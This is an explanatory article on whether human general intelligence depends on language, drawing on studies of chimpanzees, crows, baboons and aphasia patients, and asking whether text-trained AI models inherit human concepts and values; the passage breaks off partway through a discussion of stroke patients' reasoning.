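# Does human general intelligence depend on language, and do AI models trained on text inherit human concepts and values?

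## What would it mean for general intelligence to depend on language?

People can learn to do almost anything, from tracking animals to filing tax returns, including many things for which evolution cannot have prepared them. They are also the only species with language in the full sense of the word. An old explanation is that humans can think about so much because they have language to think with, or to learn from. Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, recalls that Descartes took the ability to reply sensibly to whatever one hears as a mark of reason, and quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's speculation that minds with and without language may be too different for both to be called minds. Many cognitive scientists hold nearly the opposite view, that people use language to pass on thoughts they could have had without it.

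Whether general intelligence depends on language bears on what separates people from other animals and on what a child loses by growing up without a language. It also matters for AI, because large language models learn mostly from text that people wrote and yet perform a very wide range of tasks. In *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, Lupyan et al. (2026) ask whether it is a coincidence that these advances in AI came from training on natural language, and whether language might matter more to human intelligence than most cognitive scientists have assumed. If human general intelligence comes from something in language, the models' range is less surprising, and they may also have learned human ways of categorizing the world. Otherwise, their range needs another explanation, and we cannot assume that their concepts resemble ours.

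### Generality, the g factor and skill

Generality means the ability to learn and reason in many unrelated domains, including new ones. A domain is a subject matter, such as number, location, or the goals and desires of other agents. Rothschild adds that a general reasoner must be able to combine information from different domains in a single inference. For example, someone deciding whether to climb down a rope must judge both whether the rope will hold and whether the friend at the top will keep hold of it. Rothschild admits that this definition bases its list of domains on humans. Chollet raises the same issue in AI research in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), asking whether human intelligence is universal or only broad and still fairly specialised.

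Psychologists use "general intelligence" in a different sense. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single underlying factor, *g*, to explain this. Krakauer (2026) writes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the term describes correlations between abilities, not simply how many abilities there are. If everyone in a population had exactly the same scores, there would be no correlations and so no *g* to extract, however versatile those people were. Researchers have also reported a *g* factor in mice, which cannot learn anything like the range of tasks that humans can.

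The same caution applies to language models. Krakauer analyzed the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks as if the models were people taking a battery of tests. A single component accounted for 90% of the variation among them, compared with 40 to 60% in typical human test batteries. But the models were released over several years, and later ones were better at everything, which raises the correlations between benchmarks. Overlapping training data may raise them further. The 90% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many domains any one model can handle.

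Generality also differs from skill in one domain. A chess program can beat every human player and be useless at anything else. According to Krakauer, Chollet has argued that benchmark scores measure skill, and that developers can produce skill with enough training data without producing any general capacity to reason. A good test of generality therefore has to include tasks unlike those the person, animal or machine has practised.

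### What counts as language

Language here means a system of words and structure for combining them, whether spoken, written or signed. An English speaker knows what "dog", "man" and "bite" mean, and also knows that "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" describe different events. In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) distinguish this system from speech, which is only one way of producing and understanding language. They argue that the brain areas discovered by the nineteenth-century neurologists Broca and Wernicke are used to plan the movements of speech and perceive its sounds. A different set of areas, the language network, is mostly on the left side of the brain and responds to words and sentence structure in speech, writing and sign. A stroke patient who cannot articulate words may therefore still have language,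 and a fluent signer who has never spoken has it too.

Communication is broader than language. Animals call, babies point, and people who share no language can trade. Symbols are broader too, since numerals, musical scores and circuit diagrams all stand for things without being words in a sentence. Fedorenko and colleagues give the example of nine objects, which a person can compress into the word "nine" or the numeral "9". Only the word is linguistic. So a finding that some kind of thinking needs symbols would not show that it needs language.

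The linguist Noam Chomsky uses the word "language" more narrowly. In *Minimal Computation and the Architecture of Language* (2016), he defines a language as an internal procedure that joins two items, such as "read" and "books", into a new unit and can repeat this step without limit. Sounds and word order come afterwards, when a speaker turns the structure into something others can perceive. The two sides of the dispute could therefore have been talking about different things, one about an inner system and the other about its outward use. But Fedorenko and colleagues suggest that the language network corresponds to the abstract system Chomsky and his co-authors had in mind, because it handles meaning and structure whether words are heard or read. If so, experiments can test that system's role in thinking.

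### How claims of dependence differ

"Thought depends on language" can mean many different claims, and evidence against one is often not evidence against the others. Fedorenko and colleagues list four dimensions along which these claims vary.

- **Which kinds of thought.** Some theorists say that all thought needs language, or at least all thought that could be true or false. Others limit the claim to particular kinds, such as reasoning about other minds.
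- **Necessary or merely helpful.** Language might make a kind of thinking possible, or it might only make it faster or more accurate.
- **Which features of language.** The important thing might be something that every language has, such as words and sentence structure, or something peculiar to one language, such as a grammatical distinction or a word for a particular concept.
- **During development or in the mature mind.** Language might help a child to acquire an ability that an adult then exercises without it. It might also remain in use for life.

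The strongest claims about language and thought are the easiest to refute. A single person who reasons well without language would disprove the view that all thought requires it. A claim that language helps with some kinds of thinking is harder to test, because its defenders must first say which tasks should benefit and under what conditions.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers supplies a fifth distinction, between language as a medium of thought and language as a channel for knowledge. In *The cognitive functions of language*, he thinks everyone should accept that people learn concepts such as *electron* and *DNA* from others, through language, rather than working them out alone. This shows that people need language to acquire such concepts, but a physicist might still think about electrons later without using sentences. To call language a medium is to make the further claim that some thoughts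 consist partly of sentences and cannot occur without them. The distinction does not depend on a person's age, since an adult reading a newspaper is using language as a channel, and a child talking through a puzzle may be using it as a medium.

### The main positions

Chomsky holds that language is primarily an instrument of thought and that communication is a peripheral use of it. He argues that a system built for communication would not make the listener's job harder, as language sometimes does. In the inner structure of "which book will John read", the phrase "which book" appears both at the start and after "read", but the speaker leaves out the second copy and the listener has to work out what fills the gap. Watumull, a later defender of the tradition, argues that language is not *for* anything and that it creates thought rather than merely expressing it. Fedorenko and colleagues argue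 that the design of language suits communication. Common words tend to be short, and languages tend to keep related words close together, which makes sentences easier to produce and understand. Chomsky has cited ambiguity as a sign that communication did not shape language. They reply that thoughts do not seem ambiguous to the thinker, and that ambiguous words help communication by letting speakers reuse short forms and leave out what the listener already knows.

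Design arguments of this kind cannot settle whether people reason in language today, because a system shaped by communication could also have other uses. Carruthers gives vision as a parallel. When asked what shape the capital letter A encloses, most people picture the letter and answer "a triangle", so they use a system for seeing to think, and they might use the language system to think too. His own claim is moderate. He thinks that the mind has separate systems for physical objects, other minds, number and so on, that each can operate without language, and that people use the structure of sentences to combine what those systems produce. Of all the medium views, this one bears most directly on generality, because it makes human inference across domains depend on language. He presents this as a fact about how human minds happen to work, and allows that other creatures could combine the outputs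 by other means.

In *Précis of What Babies Know*, the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke (2023) describes six systems of core knowledge that appear early in life, each specific to a domain. According to the encyclopaedia article *Elizabeth Spelke*, she holds that natural language lets people combine information across these domains, and that this may explain uniquely human mathematics and abstract reasoning. Hers is one of several theories that treat language as a scaffold, meaning a support that helps an ability develop and may not be needed afterwards. The Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky developed the classic version. Carruthers reports that researchers in Vygotsky's tradition watched children talk to themselves and found that they talk more when a task is harder, and that those who talk most tend to solve more problems. That is a correlation, and abler children may just talk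 more. *Language as cognitive tool kit* (Gentner, 2016) focuses on relational reasoning, which is reasoning about how things are related (as "same" or "larger than", for instance) instead of what each looks like. In Gentner's view, learning and using words for relations makes possible some reasoning that people could not do without such a symbol system.

Other theorists think that language keeps helping thought, unlike a scaffold, which comes down when the building is finished. The philosopher Andy Clark compares language to a tool. Writing an idea down reduces the load on memory and gives the writer something to inspect, and silent speech may help in some of the same ways. On his account, each thought can occur without words, but language matters when reasoning takes many steps. Dove, in *More than a Scaffold*, calls language a "neuroenhancement", a lasting addition to the brain's conceptual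 system. Lupyan et al. also think that language keeps helping in adulthood, but they deny that this makes it the medium of thinking.

Finally, some researchers look for the source of human ability outside the individual. The psychologist Michael Tomasello argues that the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines split are too few for evolution to have built many new mental systems. He proposes that one or two changes, chiefly a better understanding of other minds, allowed people to learn from one another and culture to accumulate. Lupyan et al. cite the anthropologist Joseph Henrich for a related view, that human intelligence owes less to individual brainpower than to language and the rest of culture.

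| Language as | Proponents | Which thinking, and how much it needs language | When | Medium or channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium of thought | Chomsky, Carruthers | Necessary: for open-ended thought in general (Chomsky), for thought that joins domains (Carruthers) | In the mature mind too | Medium |
| Tool for communication | Fedorenko and colleagues | Not necessary for any kind tested so far | Throughout life | Channel |
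| Developmental scaffold | Vygotsky, Spelke, Gentner | Helpful or necessary for problem-solving, combining domains or relational reasoning | Mainly childhood | Varies by author |
| Continuing aid | Clark, Lupyan et al. | Helpful for abstract thought and long chains of reasoning | Childhood and adulthood | Channel, and a tool alongside thought |
| Carrier of culture | Tomasello, Henrich | Needed for much of what a community has worked out over generations | Throughout life | Channel |

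Several of these positions are compatible. Fedorenko and colleagues call language a powerful tool for transmitting cultural knowledge, so they could accept most of what Henrich says. The main disagreement is over whether language is the medium of thought. The brain and aphasia evidence favours Fedorenko and colleagues' view that it is not, for adults. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) report some of the newest evidence in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, but they say that their research does not address how children learn to reason.

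### From human minds to language models

A language model is a large neural network, which is a program containing billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it in two stages. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy", it should put a high probability on "dog". The training procedure compares the prediction with the token that came next, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. In post-training, developers push the model towards wanted behaviour or success at tasks by showing it examples, such as a good summary, or by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a computer can check. Lupyan et al. point out that the examples work only because pretraining has already produced a capable model.

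The leading AI models of 2026 learn from images, computer code and rewards for completing tasks as well as from prose, so the label "text-trained" is only approximately accurate. Their abilities are therefore weaker evidence about the role of language in intelligence than those of a model trained only on prose would be.

An argument with four premises leads from the human question to a hope about AI:

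1. Human generality rests on abstractions that language carries.
2. A model that learns to predict human text recovers those abstractions.
3. A model that has recovered them shares human conceptual structure, meaning that it groups, separates and relates things much as people do.
4. Shared conceptual structure helps the model to learn human values.

An abstraction here is a concept, such as "seven", "same" or "debt", that leaves out the details of particular cases. Lupyan et al. defend versions of the first two premises. The other two extend the argument to value learning. This means getting an AI system to infer what people value from examples, feedback or descriptions, and to act on those values.

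The opening premise is only that language carries the abstractions, which is consistent with the channel view. It can be true even if nobody thinks in sentences. An adult who loses language and still reasons well is therefore not a counterexample, because that person acquired the abstractions years earlier. Someone who grew up without a language and could still reason in every domain would be a much more serious counterexample.

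Either premise could be false while the other is true. Tenenbaum (2026) believes that human generality rests on something older than language. He argues in *Language Is Not All You Need* that children and animals already build models of the world and plan with them, and that language then greatly extends this ability. Even if he is right, text might still contain enough of what people know to make a model general, though it would have become general in a different way from humans. Conversely, language might be the source of human generality, but a model trained to predict text might fail to learn what matters from it. Tenenbaum suspects something like this, and expects systems that learn only predictive patterns to generalise unreliably. Lupyan et al. reply that a model must learn the structure that produced the text to predict it accurately across so many subjects.

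A model could also have every human abstraction but organise them in a way people would find strange, as two libraries can hold the same books but shelve them differently. Even if a model's concepts closely matched ours, that might help it little with values. It could sort acts into cruel and kind exactly as people do and still have to learn how much people mind cruelty, what they would give up to prevent it, and whose judgement to follow when they disagree. It would then have to act on the answers, which is also part of value learning.

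## How far do animals get without language?

If abstract thought depends on language, animals should fail at tasks that require abstract thought. Much of the research concerns relational reasoning, especially the relation "same", which holds between two apples and between two bottles.

### Matching one relation to another

In the standard test, relational matching-to-sample, the experimenter shows the animal a pair of identical items, AA, then offers it two new pairs, BB and CD. BB is correct because its items are also identical. On other trials the sample is a mismatched pair such as CD, and the animal should choose another mismatched pair, EF, over BB. The correct pair never shares an item with the sample, so looking for a familiar shape or colour does not help. The animal has to register the relation within each pair and compare those relations.

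The psychologist David Premack taught chimpanzees to use plastic pieces as words. Chimpanzees with this training could match two apples to two bottles, since each pair contained two of the same thing. Others could match an apple to an apple but failed when they had to match relations. In 1983, Premack proposed that only an animal with an elaborate symbol system can represent such abstract relations. If he was right, this was strong evidence for the importance of symbols, because the animals that passed and those that failed were all chimpanzees.

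Thompson, Oden and Boysen (1997), in *Language-naive chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) judge relations between relations*, found that much less training was enough. They tested three chimpanzees that had no language training but had learned to associate arbitrary tokens with abstract relations, and the three did as well as Sarah, a chimpanzee with a history of language training and analogy problems. Christie and Gentner (2014) report that chimpanzees with symbolic training can pass in as few as 32 trials. A token may help by giving the animal something concrete to match. If AA and BB both bring the token for "same" to mind, the animal only has to notice that the two tokens are alike.

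Some animals can learn relational matching without tokens. Fagot and Thompson (2011), in *Generalized Relational Matching by Guinea Baboons*, trained 29 baboons to match pairs of shapes. Six learned the task, and five of those could then match pairs they had not seen before. After a break of nearly a year, the baboons relearned the task much faster than they had first learned it, according to CNRS's *Monkeys also reason through analogy* (2011). But the other 23 never learned it, so the task is clearly very hard for baboons.

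Crows did better, with no training on relations. In *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning*, Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues (2015) first taught two hooded crows to match single cards by colour, shape or number of items. They then tested the crows with pairs. Each session had 36 trials in which one pair physically resembled the sample and 12 relational trials in which no pair did. On the relational trials the crows found mealworms whichever pair they chose, so the reward could not teach them the answer. Over 288 relational trials each, one crow chose correctly 69% of the time and the other 75%, where guessing would give 50%. They averaged 78% in the first session with each kind of stimulus, so they did not learn the rule gradually during the test.

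Smirnova and colleagues think earlier practice at matching identical items gave the crows a broad concept of sameness. They point out that a gorilla and some orangutans had also matched relations after training only on identical items. Obozova, Smirnova and colleagues later found the same ability in parrots (*Analogical reasoning in amazons*). Premack's claim that animals need symbols for this task is therefore wrong, although symbols may make it much easier to learn.

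The successful animals may not have been using the concepts "same" and "different". They could have chosen the display that looked about as varied as the sample. Fagot, Wasserman and Young, in *Discriminating the relation between relations*, found signs of this in two baboons that matched displays of 16 pictures. The usual measure of variety is entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the display taken up by picture i. Entropy is 0 bits for sixteen copies of one picture and 4 bits for sixteen different pictures. When the experimenters changed the number of pictures, or mixed repeated pictures with different ones, the results suggested that entropy strongly influenced the baboons' choices.

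A pair has an entropy of 0 bits if its items match and 1 bit if they differ. This difference is smaller than in larger arrays, so the cue is weaker but still present. Flemming and colleagues (2013, *Baboons, like humans, solve analogy by categorical abstraction of relations*) gave baboons and people a task that they could solve using either entropy or the categories "same" and "different", and concluded that both species used the categories. The crow experiment did not separate the two explanations.

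### Numerals and self-control

Symbols can also help an animal use knowledge it already has. Sarah Boysen and Gary Berntson let chimpanzees point to one of two dishes of sweets, then gave them the other dish instead. The chimpanzees kept pointing to the larger amount, even though pointing to the smaller one would have got them more sweets. Boysen, Berntson and colleagues (1996), in *Quantity-based interference and symbolic representations in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, then replaced the sweets with Arabic numerals, and all the chimpanzees immediately did better at choosing the smaller number. Boysen, Mukobi and Berntson note that these chimpanzees had already learned what the numerals meant.

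The numerals helped quickly, so the chimpanzees probably already understood the rule but could not resist reaching for the bigger pile. If they had not understood it, numerals should have helped only after a period of learning. The numeral 6 represents six sweets without looking like something to eat. Vlamings and colleagues (2006) describe Boysen and Berntson's explanation similarly, saying that numerals let the animals process quantity with less interference from the appeal of food.

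On this account, the numerals did not give the chimpanzees a new concept, and something other than a symbol might have worked as well. Vlamings and colleagues found that great apes also did better at the reversed task when the food was covered. The experiments are good evidence that symbols can aid self-control, but not that they are necessary for it.

### Changing a belief when the evidence changes

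Good reasoners also give up a belief when better evidence contradicts it. *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) tested this at a sanctuary in Uganda, with chimpanzees that had no symbol training. An experimenter hid food in one of several containers and gave the chimpanzee a clue. After choosing a container, the chimpanzee received another clue and could choose again. Seeing the food counted as strong evidence, and hearing a rattle as weak evidence.

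404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds* describes five experiments with groups of 15 to 23 chimpanzees. In the first two, the animals tended to follow the stronger clue, whichever came first. In the third, the experimenter removed the container with the strong clue, and the chimpanzees mostly chose the one with the weak clue over an empty one, so they had not forgotten the weaker evidence. In the fourth, they were more likely to change their minds after a new kind of clue than after a repeat of the same clue. Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can't We?* (2025) reports that rational choices were two or three times as common as the alternatives across the experiments.

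The fifth experiment is the hardest to explain without some form of reasoning. A chimpanzee heard a rattle and chose that container, and then the experimenter took out either a stone or a leaf. A stone could have made the noise, so the rattle was no longer a reason to expect food, but it still was if the object was a leaf, which could not have rattled. In a visual version, the chimpanzee seemed to see food through blurry glass, and the experimenter then revealed either a picture of an apple or a clear screen. The conference abstract *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026) reports that in both versions, 22 chimpanzees switched significantly more often when the new information undermined the old (χ² = 16.27, p < .001). An animal that merely avoided containers with inedible things in them would have reacted to the leaf as well as the stone.

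Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, studied a simpler inference, that if food is in cup A or cup B and it is not in A, it must be in B. Animals can pass many versions of this task by avoiding a cup they know to be empty. Jones and Call therefore let chimpanzees swap their choice for a smaller but certain reward. The chimpanzees were more likely to swap when they had not seen where the food went, which suggests that they knew they might be wrong. They also kept or changed their choice depending on what they learned was in the cup they had not chosen.

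These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that all reasoning takes place in sentences, but they don't show what chimpanzees think in instead. Christopher Krupenye, a psychologist who was not involved in the belief-revision study, suggests in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that they might think in pictures. Schleihauf thinks the important difference between humans and chimpanzees may be social, because people ask one another for reasons.

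Evidence for a social difference is mixed. The review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* describes an experiment in which chimpanzees and five-year-old children both rechecked two boxes when a second view conflicted with the first. When a partner disagreed with them, children tended to recheck, while chimpanzees ignored the disagreement. But the 2026 conference abstract reports that chimpanzees took account of a competitor's choice. They changed their minds more often when the competitor had strong evidence and they had none than when it was the other way round. That effect only just reached statistical significance (p = .043), so the experiment needs repeating.

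### A bonobo's pretend juice

To pretend, an animal has to keep an imagined situation in mind without confusing it with the real one. *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo* (Bastos and Krupenye, 2026) tested this in an ape who communicated with people through a keyboard of symbols, called lexigrams, and understood some spoken English. Kanzi first pointed correctly on all 18 training trials with real juice. An experimenter then pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty cups, pretended to pour one cup back into the jug, and asked Kanzi where the juice was.

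Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend* reports that Kanzi chose the right cup 68% of the time with pretend juice and 68.9% with a pretend grape. He received no reward for correct answers in the juice test. When offered real or pretend juice in another experiment, he chose the real juice 77.8% of the time, so he probably did not think the empty cup was full.

In Scientific American's *Do apes have an imagination?*, the psychologist Daniel Povinelli objects that Kanzi may just have noticed which cup the researcher had left alone. The comparison with real juice does little to answer this objection. In the Live Science article, the developmental psychologist Paul Harris notes that two-year-olds invent pretend games, whereas Kanzi only followed one that people had set up.

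Even on the more generous interpretation, Kanzi's results cannot show what apes do without symbols, because he had learned lexigrams. Wild apes have been seen behaving as if they were pretending, for example by carrying sticks as though they were infants, but it is hard to tell from observation what they had in mind. Kanzi's results are also poor evidence that symbols caused the ability, since he had spent much of his life with people and was not compared with a bonobo that had the same upbringing without lexigrams.

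### Do animals see squares as special?

People find it easier to spot an odd shape among squares than among irregular quadrilaterals. Sablé-Meyer, Fagot and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitivity to geometric shape regularity in humans and baboons*, proposed that this sets humans apart from other primates. They showed humans and baboons six quadrilaterals. Five differed only in size and rotation, and the sixth had one corner moved by a fixed distance.

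*Humans have a unique sense of geometry* (Collège de France, 2021) reports that people did better with regular shapes, such as squares, than with irregular ones. This was true of 605 French adults, of schoolchildren, and of 22 unschooled Himba adults in Namibia, whose language has few words for geometry. The researchers also trained 26 baboons. Eleven became about as accurate overall as kindergarten pupils, but they did no better with squares than with irregular shapes, and after more than 8,000 trials they still made mistakes about half the time.

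In *Crows recognize geometric regularity*, Schmidbauer, Hahn and Nieder (2025) trained two carrion crows to peck the odd one out among stars, crescents and other figures, and then showed them quadrilaterals. One crow was right on 48% of its first 60 trials and the other on 57%, where guessing would give 17%. Unlike the baboons, both did better with more regular shapes from the early trials on. But the researchers had made the odd shape by moving one corner by 75% of the average distance between corners, compared with 33% for the baboons, which made it easier to see. The crows also had to meet a stricter standard in training. The baboons may have shown no such effect because their version was too hard, so the two studies do not show that crows are better at geometry than baboons.

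In *Continuity in geometric intuition between humans and monkeys*, Li, Boni and colleagues (2026) directly challenge the claim about primates. They taught four macaques and four baboons to match shapes, and gave the same task to American preschoolers and to Tsimane' adults in Bolivia, who had little schooling. For each pair of shapes, they calculated how differently early visual areas of the brain would respond to the two, how differently a later area that recognises objects would respond, and how much the shapes differed on a list of properties such as right angles and parallel sides. If an animal relies on one of these differences to tell shapes apart, it should make more mistakes when that difference is small.

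All the groups relied partly on the list of properties. Li and colleagues also reanalysed the 2021 data and estimated the list's influence at 0.62 for baboons, 0.65 for preschoolers and 1.06 for Himba adults. So the baboons looked much like young children in the same data that had seemed to set them apart from humans. Calling the list "symbolic" may be misleading, though, because a purely visual comparison of the shapes, all turned upright first, predicted choices almost as well. Both species may be rotating mental images, with humans doing it better.

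Even a sharp difference between people and baboons would not have pointed to natural language as the cause. Dehaene (2024), who co-wrote the 2021 study, attributes the human results to a language of thought, a proposed mental code in which thoughts have parts and structure. In his account, the code contains a few numerical and geometrical elements and a rule for repeating them, so a zigzag becomes a short instruction to repeat one step. People could have such a code without words for what it represents, as the Himba results suggest.

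### The case for a deep discontinuity

In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Povinelli make the most influential argument that animals lack higher-order relational reasoning. They accept that animals learn a great deal about their surroundings and can respond to relations they perceive, but they think only humans reason about the structure of relations apart from the things related, and do so systematically across domains. For example, someone who compares an atom to the solar system ignores what electrons and planets look like and matches their roles, since each orbits something. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli argue that an animal can choose BB after seeing AA without such reasoning, by comparing how varied the displays are, and they look for similarly simple explanations of animals' success at tasks involving causes, rules and other minds.

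One reply is that such explanations are too easy to find, since a determined sceptic could explain away much of what young children do in the same way. The objection has some force, but experimenters can test a simple explanation if it makes a definite prediction, and Flemming and colleagues tested the variability explanation in baboons. The stone-and-leaf experiment is also difficult for Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli to explain, because the chimpanzees seem to have judged whether one observation undermined another as evidence. That is a relation about a relation, and looking at how varied the objects are would not reveal it. But the task still concerns food in a box, and no animal in these experiments has carried a structure from one subject to an entirely different one, as people do when they talk about electricity as if it were flowing water.

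Dedre Gentner and Stella Christie replied in a commentary that the gap is real but that Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli give too little credit to language. They argue that people need a symbol system such as language to use their relational ability, and cite as evidence the chimpanzees that passed relational matching after symbol training. Crow and parrot results published since then weaken the claim that relational matching requires symbols. They leave open whether richer analogies do, because the experiments did not test them.

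Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli doubt that language alone explains the gap between human and animal minds. They think human brains evolved a new way of representing relations, which language also draws on. Their evidence for a large gap is therefore not, by itself, evidence that language produced it.

### General ability within a species

*The Evolution of General Intelligence* (2017), by Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik, reviews evidence that animals use a more general ability in these tests, not just a separate specialised one for each. The studies apply Spearman's method to animals. In mice, scores on different tasks often correlate, even when the tasks involve different senses and rewards. The evidence for primates is less consistent, and some test batteries have revealed no general factor. But comparisons between primate species suggest that those that do well in one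 area tend to do well in others.

These correlations show that a general factor can exist without language. As Krakauer's point about *g* implies, we can infer much less from them about how many domains an animal can handle. Some of the correlation may also come from differences in health or fearfulness, which affect performance on nearly any test. Still, the findings are evidence against the view that animals have only isolated mental systems and that generality first appears with language.

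### Is language responsible for the human lead?

Humans go much further than any of these animals. But a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, human childhood is unusually long, and people learn far more from one another. Any of these differences could contribute to general intelligence, and language would have evolved alongside them. Li and colleagues suggest that people have a greater capacity to process information, which they use to build more abstract versions of representations they share with other primates. That would produce a large gap between species even if language contributed little. Comparing humans with chimpanzees cannot separate these explanations, because the two species differ in all these ways.

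Experiments that train some members of a species to use symbols are more informative than comparisons between species, because brain size and evolutionary history stay nearly constant. But symbol training is rarely the only difference between the groups. Symbol-trained apes usually also have years of human company and practice at paying attention to experimenters. The samples are also small, and Thompson and colleagues compared just three chimpanzees with one. A better experiment would randomly assign apes to training with tokens or an equal amount of training without them, then test both groups on new relations.

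Boysen and Berntson's experiments avoid part of this problem because they tested each chimpanzee with both sweets and numerals. An animal's upbringing therefore cannot explain why it chose better with numerals than with sweets. This is some of the best evidence that symbols can change how an animal uses its knowledge. But experiments with numerals, or with tokens for "same" and "different", don't require animals to combine symbols into sentences, so they cannot test the idea that people owe their general intelligence to grammar.

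## Do adults need language in order to reason?

Chimpanzees and crows can reason about some things without language, but adult humans may have come to do much of their reasoning in words after a lifetime of talking. Aphasia is the loss or impairment of language caused by brain damage, usually from a stroke. Psychologists can check whether adults need language to reason by testing what people with aphasia can still work out.

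### Dissociation and association

If people reason in sentences, someone who can no longer form or understand sentences should be unable to reason. Neuropsychologists call it a dissociation when a patient has lost language but still reasons normally. Such a case counts against the claim that reasoning requires language, but language might still help, since the patient may have reasoned better before the injury.

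The opposite finding, that people with aphasia tend to reason badly, is harder to interpret. It could mean that reasoning depends on language, or that it depends on brain areas close to the language areas, since a stroke often damages both. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, the language network spreads across large parts of the left frontal and temporal lobes, and small injuries within it do not cause severe or lasting aphasia. People with severe aphasia have therefore usually lost a lot of brain tissue, and probably some abilities besides language.

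Conversely, some people have good language but reason poorly. Fedorenko and colleagues give the examples of Down syndrome and Williams syndrome, in which people have intellectual disabilities but nearly typical language. Language is therefore not sufficient for good reasoning, whether or not it is necessary.

Some adults with severely impaired grammar can still reason. In 2000, Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described a patient who had lost grammar but could still reason about causes and about what other people believe. In 2005, Varley and colleagues described patients who had lost grammar but could still do arithmetic. Ian Apperly and colleagues later reported that another patient with severely impaired grammar passed false-belief tasks, which test whether someone can predict what a person with a mistaken belief will do. The patient also passed a harder version, which tests reasoning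 about what one person thinks another person believes.

These patients may have kept more language than their grammar scores suggest. In *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (2015), Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues point out that Varley and Siegal had to train their patient to understand the belief test. They argue that anyone who can follow instructions about beliefs has probably not lost language completely.

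### Logical reasoning in the scanner

Until recently there was little good evidence about formal logic, the kind of thinking philosophers have most often linked to language. Kean and colleagues studied it in healthy adults and in people with aphasia. They scanned 29 healthy adults with fMRI, which measures brain activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. The language network is in a slightly different place in each person, so they first found the areas in each participant that responded more to sentences than to strings of made-up words. They then measured how those areas responded to three kinds of reasoning, with at least 17 people doing each task.

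One task required induction, or working out a general rule from examples. Participants saw one list of numbers turn into another, such as [5, 7] into [7, 5, 7], and had to guess the rule and apply it to a new list. Some rules were arithmetical, such as adding 2 to every number, while others removed repeated numbers or moved part of the list. After eight attempts, the researchers revealed the rule and asked participants to apply it to two more lists, which still involved handling lists of numbers but no longer required discovering a rule.

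The deduction task used syllogisms, in which a conclusion may or may not follow from two premises. Suppose that if a block is large, it is not yellow. It is easy to conclude that a large block is not yellow, but it takes more thought to conclude that a yellow block is not large. The sentences in the two problems are almost identical, so the extra difficulty is in the logic. In half of the problems, invented words such as "tep" replaced the real ones.

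In the third task, participants picked the odd one out of four geometric patterns. They had to work out a rule to solve the hard problems, but could solve the easy ones just by noticing which shape looked different.

If people use the language network to reason, it should be more active when the reasoning is harder. Kean and colleagues also measured the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas on both sides of the brain that responds to many kinds of difficult tasks. The numbers below are percentage changes in the fMRI signal.

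| Task | Comparison | Language network | Multiple demand network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | Finding a rule or applying one | +0.26 (p = .02) | Clear increase |
| Syllogisms | Hard or easy | −0.04 (p = .71) | No reliable increase |
| Geometric patterns | Hard or easy | +0.15 (p = .12) | Clear increase |

By comparison, sentences raised activity in the language network by 1.55 more than made-up words did. The increase for finding a rule was about a sixth as large. It was statistically reliable, so the network was involved to some degree, but it responded no more strongly while people looked for a rule than while they read made-up words. Some participants may have been describing the rules to themselves, though the experiment cannot show whether they were or whether it helped.

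The syllogisms activated the language network about as much as ordinary sentences, because participants had to read them. Harder problems did not activate it more, although participants were slower and less accurate on them. A search of the whole brain found other frontal and parietal areas that responded more strongly to harder deductions. These areas were separate from the multiple demand network, so even logical reasoning does not seem to happen in just one system.

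Scans of this kind cannot rule out every use of language. Kean and colleagues accept that fMRI might miss brief activity in the language network, and suggest looking for it with electrodes inside the brain. Even strong activity in the network would not have shown that people need it to reason, so the study also included people with damage to it.

### Two men with severe aphasia

S.A. developed aphasia at 45 after an infection between the brain and the skull, and took the tests at 78. G.S. had a stroke at 48 and took them at 50. Both men had extensive damage to the left frontal and temporal lobes and scored at or near chance on several tests of grammar. They had great difficulty telling who had splashed whom in a sentence such as "The diver splashed the dolphin".

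Both men could still reason. On a paper version of the number-list task, S.A. worked out 19 of 25 rules and G.S. 39 of 40. Neither score differed significantly from those of 40 people of similar age without brain damage. G.S. could also diagram some of the rules, including one that reversed the list. On a standard matrix test, which involves choosing the missing piece of a pattern, S.A. solved 25 of 30 problems and G.S. 26. Those scores are 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above average for their ages, which puts both men in about the top 4%.

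These results are very hard to explain if people need grammar for this kind of reasoning. Two patients are far too few to estimate how people with aphasia reason on average, but they are enough to challenge the claim that grammar is necessary. Kean and colleagues looked for people with profound impairments, who are rare, because someone with milder aphasia might reason with whatever language remained.

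The narrow range of tasks is a more serious limitation. The researchers could not give S.A. and G.S. the syllogisms because they are made of sentences, and matrix problems require both induction and deduction. So there is less evidence that pure deduction survives severe aphasia. Kean and colleagues call for non-verbal tests of deduction and for tests of reasoning in more realistic situations.

### Stroke patients who reason poorly

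Baldo and colleagues reached a different conclusion by comparing the test scores of 37 stroke patients with aphasia and 23 without. All of them had had a single stroke, on the left side of the brain. In the Picture Arrangement test, people put drawings in order to make a story, such as the stages of cooking a meal. Those with aphasia scored 34.8% on average, and those without scored 60.8%. On a test of matching photographs of faces, which takes little reasoning, the averages were 81% and 84%.

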